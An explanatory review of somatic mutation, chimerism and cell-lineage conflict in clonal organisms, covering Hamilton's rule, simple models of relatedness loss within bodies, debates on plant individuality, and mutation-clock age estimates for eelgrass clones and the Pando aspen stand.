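# Somatic mutation, chimerism and allorecognition in clonal organisms

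## What a clone is and how its parts come to differ

A clone is everything that grows by cell division from one fertilised egg. A human body is a clone of cells, and a stand of aspen is a clone of trees if all its trunks sprout from the roots of one original seedling. Each division copies the parent cell's DNA, so a clone can be treated as genetically uniform for many purposes, but genetic differences can arise within a body in two ways. First, copying errors and badly repaired damage change the DNA of single cells during growth, and the descendants of those cells inherit the change. Biologists call such a change a somatic mutation, and a body whose cells differ through mutation a mosaic. Second, in many species separate individuals can grow together into a chimera, a body containing cells that descend from two or more fertilised eggs. Species whose members fuse often have some form of allorecognition,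 the ability to tell an individual's own tissue from that of another member of the species, which limits which individuals can join.

Every human body is a mosaic of genetically different cells. *Reconstruction of cell diversity and cell lineages from somatic mutations* quotes an estimate that a cell of the early human embryo gains 2.8 mutations each time it copies its DNA, so a person's first two cells probably differ already. Over a lifetime, the body's total may pass 10¹⁵ (a million billion), according to Gordenin, Sauty and colleagues (2026) in *Integrated map of somatic mosaicism across human tissues in 25 individuals*. But these mutations are spread across tens of trillions of cells, and most probably do little or nothing.

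The word "individual" is awkward for plants and colonial animals, so biologists use "genet" and "ramet" instead. A strawberry plant sends out runners, which can root where they touch soil and grow into new plants. All the plants that trace back to one seed make up one genet, even if the runners between them are cut. Each rooted plant is a ramet, a repeated unit (or module) that can often live alone. Aspen trunks and coral polyps are also ramets. Reusch, Baums and Werner (2021), in *Evolution via somatic genetic variation in modular species*, define the genet as an asexual population of ramets. The word "population" fits because ramets multiply and die, and once mutations accumulate, they also differ in ways that their offshoots inherit.

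A chimera is an organism made up of more than one genet. Some sea squirts, which are marine animals, grow as sheets of connected bodies, and when two of these colonies meet on a rock, they may fuse and share blood vessels. The result looks like one colony but contains two genets, each from its own egg. The two genets will carry different alleles (alternative versions of a gene) at many genes, whereas a single mutation usually changes one gene in one cell.

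### Mosaics and chimeras

A 2004 review by Pineda-Krch and Lehtilä treated mosaicism and chimerism largely together, as forms of genetic heterogeneity within organisms. In a short reply, *Mosaicism and chimerism as components of intraorganismal genetic heterogeneity*, Santelices (2004) objected that this confuses their costs and benefits. A mosaic starts with one or a few mutant cells among many others, while a chimera usually starts with a large mass of genetically different cells, and this difference affects which lineage wins if the two compete inside the body. Fusion, unlike mutation, also makes the body bigger immediately, with any gains in growth, survival and reproduction that come with size. Any organism can become a mosaic, but among plants and animals Santelices found chimeras mainly in seaweeds and colonial marine animals such as sponges, corals and sea squirts; fungi also fuse.

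He also argued that recognition systems can stop a chimera from forming, but he knew of no mechanism that prevents mosaicism; selection among cells and the shedding of parts only remove mutant cells that already exist. The claim about mosaicism now looks too strong. Reusch and colleagues note that some plants and fungi carry far fewer somatic mutations than biologists expected, which suggests that these species can keep their mutation rate low. Still, nothing known blocks mutation entirely, the way a failed match can block fusion.

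Santelices thought mosaics mattered more than chimeras for inheritance. A mutation in the growing tip of a seaweed can pass to a new plant when a branch breaks off, whereas the fused tissue of a chimera often sits in the base or holdfast, and modules that grow later usually contain only one of the lineages. His argument is weak for sea squirts, which he included among his examples, because a lineage in a fused sea squirt can leave offspring without building any modules. *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) reports that some strains of the sea squirt *Botryllus* contribute nothing to the shared body after fusion and persist only as stem cells in the blood and in the gonads.

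### Why the matter is larger in plants and corals than in humans

Humans are a unitary species. Their growth follows a fixed plan, their organs depend on one another, and a tumour in one organ can kill the whole body. Plants, corals, many fungi and colonial sea squirts are modular. They add units throughout their lives, which last centuries in some genets, so their cell lineages can pass through many more divisions and collect more mutations. A large plant or coral genet can have over a million modules at a single site. These modules can die separately, so a mutation that would kill a person may kill only one polyp in a coral.

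Modular growth also turns differences between cells into differences between whole units. A new shoot or bud grows from a sample of the parent's cells. If every cell in the sample happens to carry a certain mutation, the mutation becomes fixed in the new ramet, meaning that all its cells carry it. Reusch and colleagues call this chance process somatic genetic drift, and it is faster when the new unit starts from fewer cells. In ferns, a single cell at the shoot tip produces all new tissue, so a mutation in that cell spreads through everything the shoot grows afterwards. When a sea anemone splits in two, each half receives many cells, so the proportion of mutant cells changes much less.

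These mutations can outlast the genet only if they reach eggs, sperm or pollen. The germline is the lineage of cells that leads to reproductive cells, and the rest of the body is the soma. Once the two lineages have separated, a mutation in the soma dies with the body. The nineteenth-century biologist August Weismann built his account of heredity on this separation, which comes early in many familiar animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* sets its germline apart after four cell divisions, mice after about six and a half days and humans after several weeks. When experimenters remove the germline's founder cells from an early roundworm or sea urchin embryo, the animal otherwise develops normally, but its gonads contain no reproductive cells.

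Other animals never make the separation. Sponges, the freshwater polyp *Hydra*, planarian flatworms and colonial sea squirts keep stem cells, which go on dividing and whose descendants can take on various specialised forms. In these species, an adult's stem cells can produce both soma and germline. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin, 2024) compares the life cycles of 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae. It classes this separation as late in every plant, fungus, red alga and brown alga in the sample, and in the early-branching animals. The separation is early in only five groups: vertebrates, molluscs, annelid worms, the large group that contains insects and roundworms, and some green algae related to *Volvox*.

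The evidence that plants separate their germline late is weaker than textbooks suggest. In *Do plants have a segregated germline?*, Lanfear (2018) notes that botanists have mostly observed when cells turn into recognisable reproductive cells, which in flowering plants happens just before flowering. A lineage could have become isolated long before that without looking any different. In one experiment on the small weed *Arabidopsis*, researchers treated shoot tips with a dye that becomes visible only after a cell divides. Most cells lit up quickly, but a few first did so just after the plant had switched to flowering, suggesting that they had not divided until then. Lanfear treats this as limited evidence for early separation in one species. He thinks the evidence is much stronger for what he calls a functional germline, a group of slowly dividing cells near the centre of the shoot tip that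 supplies both soma and gametes. Such cells might go through as few as 100 divisions per generation, even in a long-lived tree. Few mutations would then accumulate on the way to the seed, so the date of separation would matter little.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin class a germline as late whenever adult stem cells produce both body cells and gametes, and Lanfear's functional germline meets that definition. A late germline allows somatic mutations to reach offspring, but many never do. Lanfear's argument concerns how many do, which also depends on the position of the mutant cell. The stem cells of a potato shoot tip lie in three layers. Amundson, Marimuthu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial variation in the mutation rate within the plant shoot apical meristem*, searched the progeny of one variety for layer-specific mutations and found those of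 the inner layers but none from the outermost.

### Why sterile body cells can evolve

Biologists care about these differences because of an old puzzle about the soma itself. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, so a gene that makes its carrier sterile ought to disappear. W. D. Hamilton's answer, from 1964, was that the gene can spread if the sterile carrier helps others that carry it too. The measure of that sharing is relatedness, written *r*: how much more likely than chance two cells or individuals are to share copies of a gene. It is 1 between members of a perfect clone, one half between full siblings and 0 between random strangers. Hamilton's rule says that selection favours help when

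*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the reproduction the helper gives up and *b* is the reproduction its help adds for the recipient. Between siblings the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Between clonal cells it only has to exceed the cost, so a cell can lose all its own reproduction and its genes still gain, provided the body as a whole reproduces more.

*Volvox* and its algal relatives show how such a gain can arise. Their cells can keep swimming for only a short time while they reproduce. In *Gonium*, whose cells are all alike, every cell has to switch between swimming and reproducing, which limits the size of the colony. *Volvox* has some cells that swim and others that reproduce, so the colony can do both at once and grow larger.

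If high relatedness makes a sterile soma possible, a loss of relatedness could undo it. The danger is a cheater, a cell lineage that takes more than its share of reproduction while contributing less to the body. (Biologists use "cheater" and "cooperation" to describe effects on reproduction, not intentions.) Even a few mutations among billions of DNA letters can matter, because the *r* in Hamilton's rule refers to the gene that controls the trait, and the average over the genome is only a stand-in for it. A newly mutated gene has no copies in neighbouring cells, so relatedness at that gene is zero even where two cells match almost everywhere else, as Howe and colleagues stress. Fusion with a genetically different individual lowers relatedness at many genes at once.

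How long such differences last depends on how a new body begins. Most animals and plants pass, at least now and then, through a single-cell bottleneck, usually the fertilised egg. All cells of the new body then descend from one cell, so a mutation present in a tenth of the parent's cells ends up in all of the offspring's cells or in none. If that one cell is a cheater that did well among cooperative neighbours, the new body is made only of cheaters and does badly. Species that bud or split can delay this separation of cheaters from cooperators for many generations, because a many-celled fragment can carry the parent's mixture with it.

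Groups that form by aggregation have no such stage. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*, free-living cells crawl together and form a fruiting body, in which some cells die as the stalk and the others become spores. Cells of different ancestry can join the same group, and a lineage that sends fewer cells to the stalk can spread. According to Howe and colleagues, multicellularity has arisen at least 25 times, mostly as loose associations whose cells can still live alone. Complex bodies with several kinds of sterile cell have evolved only in groups that grow by cell division.

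That pattern fits Hamilton's argument well, though the argument establishes only a potential for conflict. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, distinguishes potential from actual conflict. At the origin of multicellularity, the cells of a body were clones with nothing to compete over. As bodies grow, mutations make their cells genetically different, which creates potential conflict. That conflict becomes actual when, for instance, a cancer harms its host. Outside cancer, actual conflict appears to be rare, and most cancers die with the body they arise in. The clearest cases of cheaters that reach the next generation come from organisms that fuse.

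### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical models use the mutation rate, the number of cell divisions and the number of founding cells to predict how much relatedness a body's cells should lose. Their accuracy depends on those inputs, and for most species nobody has counted the founding cells.

Genome sequencing can supply some of the missing numbers, but it tends to miss mutations carried by only a few cells. Laboratories usually extract DNA from many cells together. In an organism with two copies of each gene, a new mutation present in every cell appears in about half of the DNA fragments read at that spot. If only a tenth of the cells carry the mutation, it appears in about one fragment in twenty and is hard to tell from machine error. Most studies up to 2021 therefore counted only fixed mutations, and Reusch and colleagues warn that the resulting rates may be too low. The human survey by Gordenin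 and colleagues gives an idea of how much bulk sequencing can miss. Deep sequencing of bulk tissue found 536,127 single-letter changes, while more sensitive methods that check both strands of a DNA molecule found 552,270, with little overlap between the two sets. Sequencing alone also cannot show that a difference has any effect.

Experiments give more direct evidence of conflict. Researchers can fuse colonies and breed from them to see whose cells end up in the chimera's eggs and sperm, and they can cross colonies that accept or reject each other to map the genes responsible. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin consider it unclear how often different genets fuse outside the laboratory. The most direct test of cause is experimental evolution, in which researchers keep relatedness high or low over many generations and watch whether cheaters spread. It works best in organisms such as *Dictyostelium*,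 whose cells can also live alone. Howe and colleagues suspect that this ability may keep such organisms from ever evolving a permanent body, so the results may not apply to an oak or a coral.

Comparisons across species cover the diversity of life but yield only correlations. In the sample of 129 lineages, those with an early germline had more cell types for their size, as expected if less conflict allowed more complex bodies. But the animals alone accounted for this association, and an early germline might also help by removing the need to keep cells versatile during development. A strict single-cell bottleneck, the other supposed safeguard, showed no association with the number of cell types. Tissue surveys show how common mutant or foreign cells are in ordinary bodies. When such cells turn up in a diseased organ, a survey alone cannot show whether they caused the damage, arrived to repair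 it or were there all along.

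## Models of how mutation and cell division lower relatedness inside a body

The simplest model of a growing body starts with one cell and lets all cells divide in step. After *D* rounds of division there are 2ᴰ cells, so 40 rounds produce about a trillion. Suppose that each new cell has a small chance *u* of picking up a mutation that makes it a cheater, and that cheaters divide no faster than other cells. A line of descent stays free of the mutation only if it escapes in every round, which has probability (1 − *u*)ᴰ. The expected share of cheaters is therefore

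1 − (1 − *u*)ᴰ ≈ *uD*

while *uD* is small. If *u* is one in a million and *D* is 40, the share is 0.00004, or one cell in 25,000.

This is an average over many bodies, and few bodies are close to it. A mutation in one of the first two daughter cells ends up in half the body, while a mutation in the last round stays in a single cell. Late mutations are much more common because there are more cells to mutate, and the two effects cancel, so every round adds the same expected share, *u*. Only about one body in 500 gets a cheater mutation in its first ten rounds. Microbiologists had already done similar calculations for bacterial cultures. Otto and Orive (1995) applied them to bodies in *Evolutionary Consequences of Mutation and Selection Within an Individual*, without the usual assumption that mutants stay rare.

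Now suppose that a cheater lineage grows 1 + *s* times as fast as an ordinary lineage in each round. A cheater that arises with *j* rounds still to go will have grown by an extra factor of (1 + *s*)ʲ by the end. Adding up the rounds gives

*u*[1 + (1 + *s*) + … + (1 + *s*)ᴰ⁻¹] = *u*((1 + *s*)ᴰ − 1)/*s*

With *s* = 0.1 and 40 rounds, the result is about 0.00044, eleven times the figure without an advantage. With 400 rounds it is more than 300 billion, which cannot be a share of anything. The formula really gives the ratio of cheaters to ordinary cells, and a ratio is close to a share only while cheaters are rare. Dividing the ratio by one plus itself gives the share at any stage:

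| Rounds of division | Cheater share with no advantage | Cheater share with *s* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.00004 | 0.00044 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.12 |
| 121 | 0.00012 | about 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.0004 | nearly 1 |

The 10% advantage is an assumption. To gain it, a cheater would have to divide about 14% more often than its neighbours and keep finding food and space. Real tissues restrict growth in many ways, but the right-hand column describes a body without those restrictions. It still shows that the number of divisions matters little for a mutation without an advantage but greatly for one with an advantage.

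Body size has only a weak effect on the calculation, because it enters only through *D*. A body a thousand times larger needs just ten more rounds of cell division, which raises the neutral share by a quarter. But the number of mutant cells rises more than a thousandfold, and one cell can be enough to start a cancer. Elephants and whales should therefore get far more cancer than small animals, but they do not, which is known as Peto's paradox. In *Group maintenance in clonal multicellularity*, Nedelcu and May report the usual explanation, that large animals evolved better tumour suppression, and add that slow metabolism may also have lowered the mutation rate. Either way, *u* and *s* also evolve, so a model that holds them fixed as body size increases will overstate the danger.

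### One fusion against many divisions

Fusion needs no mutation at all. Take a chimera in which one clone supplies a share *p* of the cells and another supplies 1 − *p*, and pick two cells at random. Both come from the first clone with probability *p*², both come from the second with probability (1 − *p*)², and in either case their relatedness is 1. Otherwise the cells come from different clones, whose relatedness to each other is *r*. The mean relatedness in the body is

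*p*² + (1 − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*r*

In a chimera made of two clones in equal parts, the average relatedness among cells is 0.5 if the clones are unrelated and 0.75 if they are full siblings. Even if only a tenth of the cells come from an unrelated clone, relatedness still falls to 0.82.

Similarly, if cheaters make up a share *m* of the cells in a mosaic, two random cells differ at the cheater gene with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). After 40 rounds, the chance that they match is 0.99992 if cheaters have no advantage and 0.9991 if they have the 10% advantage. An equal fusion between strangers lowers the corresponding figure by 0.5, about 6,000 times the loss from 40 rounds of neutral mutation. Neutral mutation would need nearly 700,000 rounds to cause a loss of 0.5, while cheaters with the 10% advantage need only 121. The difference between the effects of mutation and fusion therefore depends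 on how well mutants compete inside the body.

For most purposes, biologists can treat the relatedness of cells in a clonal body as exactly 1 with little loss of accuracy. Kapsetaki and Fisher do so in *Group formation*, and they call clonal relatedness necessary but not sufficient for a permanent body. For example, the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* forms clonal clumps when predators are near, and the clumps break apart when the predators leave. Relatedness in these clumps is at its maximum, but living in a group has disadvantages, such as sinking out of the light, that outweigh the benefits when there are no predators.

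### Descent and identity at a single gene

The fusion figure measures a drop in relatedness by descent, which is averaged over the whole genome and depends only on ancestry, whereas the mutation figure measures identity at one gene. Two unrelated clones may carry the same version of a gene that affects competition between cells, in which case their fusion creates no conflict over that gene. But any of the many other genes at which they differ might give one clone an advantage.

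Relatedness by descent is the useful measure for Hamilton's explanation of the sterile soma, because every cell inherits the gene for sterility from the fertilised egg. In *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions*, Queller (2000) applies that explanation to both animal bodies and insect colonies. The wider view that higher-level individuals are products of kin selection is called the "SQB programme", after Strassmann, Queller and Bourke, in Birch's *Collective action in the fraternal transitions* (2012). The measure also has experimental support. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007) report in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba* that high relatedness keeps cheater mutants under control.

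Once the soma exists, common descent does not predict whether a new mutation will undermine it, because every cell of a mosaic descends from the same egg whether cheaters make up a millionth of the body or most of it. In lecture slides from 2013, Queller illustrated this with a body that grows from one cell, where relatedness is 1 only until a mutant appears that replicates faster. The variables he listed are the mutation rate, the mutant's advantage per cell generation, and an advantage to the whole organism.

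Identity at the cheater gene can also be misleading. In the last row of the table, almost any two cells match again because almost all of them are cheaters. A test for uniformity would therefore not distinguish a body overrun by cheaters from one that has none.

### Founder cells and germlines

Four hundred rounds of cell division could take place in one very old body or over ten generations of 40 rounds each. In the second case, the outcome depends on how the organism reproduces. If it breaks into large fragments, each a representative sample of the parent's cells, the count of rounds continues from parent to offspring. Cheaters with the 10% advantage then make up nearly half of the cells by the end of the third generation and 98% by the end of the fourth.

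If every offspring instead starts from one randomly chosen cell, about 0.044% of first-generation offspring consist entirely of cheaters, and the rest begin with none. After ten generations, only about 0.44% of bodies would be cheater bodies, even if they reproduced as well as the others. They should reproduce less well, so selection between bodies would keep them even rarer.

A bottleneck has to be very narrow to work this well. If an offspring grows from *n* randomly chosen cells, it keeps on average a fraction 1 − 1/*n* of the parent's genetic mixture, which is half with two founder cells and 90% with ten. Closely related founder cells preserve less of the mixture because they are likely to match genetically, so a bud that grows from one small patch of tissue can be nearly as uniform as an offspring from a single cell. How long a mutation takes to become fixed in a plant's ramets also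 depends on the number of founder cells.

An early germline lowers *D* instead. If the cells that lead to eggs or sperm go through 20 rounds of division rather than 100, the share of neutral cheaters among them falls fivefold. If cheaters have the 10% advantage, their share falls about two-thousandfold, from 0.12 to 0.00006. Divisions inside the germline still count toward *D*, and the rest of the body gets no protection. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos base their account on this filtering effect in *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*. They define the germline as whatever can pass genetic information to later generations, regardless of the cells' appearance or location, and suggest that a soma evolves partly because it confines mutations to lineages that die with the body.

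Richard Michod and Denis Roze asked how such safeguards could evolve. In *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of individuality*, Michod modelled mutation and selection within and between organisms that have no germline, covering sexual and asexual life cycles and cells with one or two copies of each gene. In *Transitions in individuality*, Michod and Roze (1997) used a two-gene model to follow the increase of cooperation among cells and the regulation of conflict between them. A gene that regulates this conflict is called a conflict modifier, and it might do so by producing an early germline. *Cooperation and conflict in the evolution of multicellularity* (2001) concludes that conflict modifiers have to evolve before a group of cells can become an individual. Michod still gave developmental modifiers a central place in *Multi-level selection of the individual organism* (2022).

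That conclusion is too strong if it refers to a single-cell bottleneck and a separate germline. Howe and colleagues point out that many animals with permanent bodies thrive with neither. These animals may have other ways to restrain cheaters, or cheaters may arise too rarely or gain too little to matter.

The single-cell stage may also have evolved for reasons unrelated to conflict. Any sexual species passes through one anyway. For asexual reproduction, *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* offers an explanation based on growth, in which a group that sheds single cells stays as large as possible and keeps the advantages of its size. Consistent with this, Nedelcu and May describe a laboratory experiment in which *Chlamydomonas* evolved a multicellular life cycle with a single-cell stage before any genetic conflict had appeared in the groups. This stage would limit cheating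 whatever its origin, but its presence in a species is poor evidence that cheating was ever a problem.

### When competition between cells removes bad mutations

The calculations so far assume that a mutation that harms the body does not harm the cell. Most harmful mutations probably harm both. Otto and Orive cite a 1936 study of fruit flies in which 23 of 39 mutations that killed the whole fly also killed skin cells that carried two copies. They therefore focus their model on mutant cells that divide more slowly than normal, and calculate how often a parent free of mutations produces a reproductive cell that carries a mutation.

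Competition between cells inside a body can greatly reduce the number of harmful mutations passed to offspring. In an organism that gains on average one harmful mutation per genome per generation, over 50 rounds of cell division, 63% of reproductive cells carry a new mutation if mutant cells divide at the normal rate. If mutant cells divide 10% more slowly, the same equations give about 28%. Mutant cells die out or are outnumbered inside the parent, so fewer offspring have to die to remove the mutations. Otto and Orive estimated how fast real mutant cells divide, using flies in which radiation had created patches of cells with two copies of a lethal mutation. These patches appeared on 22.5% of heads, against 55.9% in a control line, which implies that the mutant cells divided at about 79% of the normal rate. Because that mutation was lethal to the fly, the estimate is of little use for judging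 mild ones, and Otto and Orive called for similar measurements on mutations that do not kill.

Competition between cells can reverse the advantage of a narrow bottleneck. Without such competition, offspring that start from several cells carry more mutations than offspring that start from one. Otto and Orive found the opposite when mutants divide more than about 2% slower than normal cells and the founder cells are a random sample of the parent. Healthy cells in a mixed set of founders then outgrow the mutants during development. The advantage of several founders disappears if each founder cell has to come from a different part of the parent, because no lineage can then replace another. It also shrinks in plants that grow from shoot tips, where every new tip starts from a few cells and chance plays a bigger part. Otto and Orive acknowledge that a body that loses many cells to selection may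 end up stunted, which the model leaves out.

These benefits do not extend to cheaters, cells with mutations that help them at the body's expense. Nedelcu and May summarise a model by Roze and Michod in which such mutations favour smaller groups of founder cells, even though the offspring then start life smaller. The best number of founder cells therefore depends on which kind of mutation does more damage, which has to be determined empirically.

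### Whether a plant can profit from its own variety

In *Plant Individuality and Multilevel Selection Theory*, the philosopher Ellen Clarke argues that internal competition can benefit plants on balance by purging harmful mutations and spreading useful ones. Her main premise is that what is good for a cell or shoot is usually good for the whole plant. A faster metabolism, for example, helps both. Mutations that help the part but harm the whole, such as those that cause cancer or degrade flowers, are a minority.

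The first model shows that cheater mutations are not harmless just because they are a minority. Suppose mutations that slow a cell lineage by 10% per round arise once per thousand divisions, and cheater mutations once per million. The slow mutants level off at about 1% of the body, because selection removes them as fast as they arise. Cheaters with a 10% advantage keep growing and pass 1% after about 73 rounds. Clarke's argument therefore depends more on her second premise, that conflict in plants rarely has serious consequences. She has good reasons for this premise. Rigid walls hold plant cells in place, so a tumour cannot spread through the body as it can in an animal. Plants can also shed failing parts and regrow from a few healthy shoot tips.

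The evidence that competition between parts of a plant changes the plant is mixed. One variegated maple has white leaf edges that lack chlorophyll, and it grows at a third of the rate of its green parent. Sometimes a bud mutates back to green. Gardeners cut these buds out because otherwise their growth makes up 95% of the foliage within ten years, on average. Barley also seems to purge mutations. When seeds were treated with X-rays, shoots that developed early carried 30–50% more mutations than late ones, which had gone through more competition between cells. In both cases, selection removed damage that people had preserved or caused.

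There is less evidence that somatic mutations help a plant adapt. Clarke cites work on one patch of goldenrod whose clones are mostly 200 to 400 years old and well suited to local conditions. On this view, sexual reproduction can't explain the fit because only eight to 25 generations of clones have passed since the last ice age. But the clones could also have happened to suit the site from the start. She also cites better evidence, though from only one species. In an experiment by Monro and Poore, variation within clones let a red seaweed adapt to a changing environment without sexual reproduction.

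Clarke also mentions the genetic mosaic hypothesis, which holds that a tree benefits from genetic differences among its branches because insects cannot adapt to all of them at once. The hypothesis requires branches to differ at genes that affect defence. At a mutation rate of one in a million per cell division, few branches would differ at any given gene, so the hypothesis requires either many such genes or a higher rate.

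Her boldest suggestion is that the shoot tips of flowering plants evolved to encourage competition among cells. The single cell at a fern's shoot tip has no competitors. Conifers have a pool of such cells, and flowering plants have several pools arranged in layers. Researchers disagree about whether layers help. Klekowski and colleagues found that layers are bad at losing harmful mutations and could not explain why they evolved. Pineda-Krch and Fagerström, using a model, found that layers remove harmful lineages quickly and also preserve stable mosaics. The trend across the three groups of plants could also have other causes. For example, a tip with many cells might survive injury better.

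Some botanists consider selection within plants a theoretical possibility that nobody has yet shown to matter in evolution. Clarke accepts that the question is open and limits her main claim to what would follow if such selection did matter.

Competition between cells is clearly useful in some cases in animals, but the body tightly controls it. *Struggle within* (Swiatczak, 2021) describes how B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, mutate their antibody genes during an infection, and the cells that bind the invader best then multiply. The mutations mostly occur in defined stretches of DNA. In a model of an inherited liver disease, cells with abnormal chromosome numbers survive better than normal ones and rebuild the organ.

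### Whether an individual has to be genetically uniform

Clarke challenges a definition of the individual. Richard Dawkins argued in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that a unit of selection must not contain too much genetic variation, and that a plant which spreads by many-celled runners therefore does not qualify. On his view, a botanist studying selection in an aspen grove would have to treat it as a population of cells. Michod included the suppression of conflict in his definition of an individual. Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen held that a group can have adaptations of its own only if selection within it has stopped completely.

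Clarke replies that no organism is uniform, so a strict test would leave no individuals, and a looser test would have to say how much variation is too much. She uses plants to argue that the amount of variation cannot settle what counts as an individual, because what matters is whether competition between the parts damages the whole. She seems right, and the first model supports her, since the same small share of mutant cells can be harmless or the start of a takeover, depending on *s*. Swiatczak reaches a similar view from human tissue, where mutation and selection are so common that he thinks bodies differ less from populations than biologists have assumed.

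This objection does not apply to every definition. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes an individual as having "attenuated" internal conflict, which allows for some conflict. The objection also does not apply to the models of Michod and Roze, because they concern how cooperation evolved and do not require perfect uniformity.

Biologists who drop the requirement of uniformity must still decide what to count as an individual. Measuring fitness requires counting offspring, and a new aspen trunk could be either an offspring or growth of the existing plant. Those who start from sexual reproduction count the whole genet as one individual, those who look for physical boundaries count trunks, and those who ask which parts can pass on their traits count shoots or growing tips. Clarke does not choose among these units and thinks selection usually acts on several at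 once.

She limits her defence of variety to mosaics because the offspring of chimeras do not generally inherit the mixture. That is reasonable for grafted trees, but fusion can matter even when the mixture is not inherited. If one partner's cells produce all the eggs and sperm, the offspring are uniform and the other partner does not reproduce.

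## Genome sequencing of clonal plants and old trees

The models need three numbers that biologists rarely have for a real organism: how many stem cells a module contains, how many of them start the next module, and how fast mutations accumulate. Eelgrass (*Zostera marina*), a flowering plant that grows in shallow seawater, is one of the few clonal species with estimates for all three. It spreads by creeping stems that send up new shoots, each of which is a ramet.

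### Mutations in some cells and in all of them

Eelgrass has two copies of each chromosome, so a fixed mutation appears in about half of the reads, the short stretches of DNA that a sequencing machine produces. On a graph of the number of mutations in a shoot at each share of reads, fixed mutations form a peak at about one half, and mosaic mutations are spread across smaller shares.

Fixed and mosaic mutations can appear in the same number of reads because the reads are a random sample. At a depth of 80 reads, a fixed mutation appears in 40 on average, but often in 35 or 45. A mutation in 80% of the cells appears in 32 on average and occasionally in 40. In *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species*, Yu, Renton and colleagues (2024) therefore counted only mutations in at least half of the reads, where few mosaic ones occur, and doubled the result. A fixed mutation is as likely to appear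 in more than half of the reads as in less than half, so the doubled count should be close to the true number of fixed mutations.

The layers of the shoot tip seldom exchange cells, so a mutation can spread to every cell of one layer without entering the others. In a leaf built from three layers, such a mutation appears in well under half of the reads, even though new shoots can keep inheriting it. Eelgrass largely avoids this problem because its leaves grow mostly or entirely from the outermost layer, and the samples were mainly leaf tissue.

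### The eelgrass clock

In *Somatic genetic drift and multilevel selection in a clonal seagrass* (2020), Yu, Boström and colleagues sequenced 24 shoots from a single large clone in Finland and found more than 7,000 mutations at the read frequency expected of a fixed mutation. Over many branchings, somatic genetic drift had turned differences between cells into differences between shoots.

In 2024, Yu and colleagues used the same process to build a clock. Suppose a shoot has *N* stem cells, each of which divides *b* times a year and gains *μ* mutations per division. The shoot then gains *Nμb* new mutations a year. If the mutations do not affect growth, every stem cell has the same chance, 1/*N*, of becoming the ancestor of all later stem cells. The number of mutations that eventually become fixed is therefore

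*Nμb* × 1/*N* = *μb*

per year. Neither *N* nor the rate of branching appears in the result. A clone that branches often fixes a few mutations at a time, and one that branches seldom fixes many at once, but over long periods both reach the same total.

The number of founder cells affects the delay before the clock becomes regular. Yu and colleagues calculated how long a new mutation takes to reach all the stem cells, averaged over the mutations that succeed. If stem cells never replace one another within a shoot, and new shoots arise by branching, the time in years is approximately

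4*N*₀ / ((1 − *N*₀²/*N*²) *r*)

where *N*₀ is the number of founder cells and *r* the number of new shoots that each shoot produces per year. From microscope images, the team estimated that the outer layer of an eelgrass shoot tip has 7 to 12 stem cells, and that three or four of them give rise to each new shoot. Eelgrass branches three to eight times a year. With seven stem cells, three founders and eight branchings, the formula gives 12/(0.816 × 8), or 1.8 years. With 12 stem cells, four founders and three branchings, it gives 16/(0.889 × 3), or 6 years. If stem cells do replace one another inside a shoot, the time is only about *N*/*b*, which is three to five weeks at 122 divisions a year. The images fit both kinds of division, so the real delay probably lies somewhere in between.

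The formula also shows that such a clock would fail as *N*₀ approaches *N*, because each new module becomes a full copy of its parent's mixture and the fixation time grows without limit. For organisms that split, the formula is 4*N*₀(1 − *N*₀/*N*)/*r*. A body with 1,000 stem cells that splits in half once a year would need about 1,000 years to reach fixation. Biologists seldom know these numbers outside the flowering plants, which makes a clock for corals harder to build.

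The team estimated the rate from clones of known age. Three had grown for about four years, mostly in tanks in Kiel, and two for 17 years in outdoor tanks in California, each from a single shoot. Fixed mutations accumulated at about one per genome, or 4.6 per billion sites, each year. Two of the three young clones had none, as expected if the clock starts with a delay.

Five clones of two ages are a weak basis for dating a clone 80 times older than the oldest of them. In the team's simulations of the same sampling scheme, the average estimate was within 8% of the true rate, but individual estimates had a standard deviation of 12–18% of the rate. An error of that size would change the oldest clone's estimated age by around 200 years. The method also assumes that clones gain mutations as fast in the cold Baltic as in California. If mutations accumulate mainly with cell division, northern clones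 might gain them more slowly and be older than estimated.

Most of the 15 wild clones that Yu and colleagues dated were under 40 years old. The four oldest were 1,403 (Finland), 847 (Norway), 352 (Estonia) and 271 (Norway) years old. Size was a poor guide to age, since the three shoots sampled from the 352-year-old Estonian clone grew within about 20 metres of each other.

A clone's genome changes very little in a thousand years. Two shoots whose lineages separated at the start of a 1,000-year-old clone would differ by about 2,000 fixed mutations, half in each lineage, or one DNA letter in about 109,000. The difference between unrelated plants can be roughly estimated from the difference between the two chromosome copies that a plant inherits from its parents. In eelgrass, these copies match at about 99.67% of sites, so they differ at one letter in 300, roughly 360 times as often as the two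 shoots. By this measure, the relatedness of the two shoots is still about 0.997. *Ocean current patterns drive the worldwide colonization of eelgrass (Zostera marina)* reports a large genomic divergence between the Pacific and the Atlantic, so plants from different oceans differ even more than this estimate implies.

### The age of Pando

Pando is a stand of quaking aspen in Utah, with about 47,000 trunks on 42.6 hectares. A trunk lives about 110 years on average, but the roots keep sending up replacements, so the clone can be far older than any of its trunks. The preprint *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando* sequenced over 500 samples from Pando and neighbouring aspens, confirmed that the stand is a single clone, and estimated its age at about 12,000 to 37,000 years.

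To afford so many samples, the team sequenced only a small part of the genome, at an average depth of about 14 reads. Pando has three copies of each chromosome, so a fixed mutation should appear in a third of the reads, and one confined to a single cell layer should appear in fewer. If that layer supplies a fifth of the leaf, the mutation should appear in one read in 15, and 13 reads would miss it about 40% of the time.

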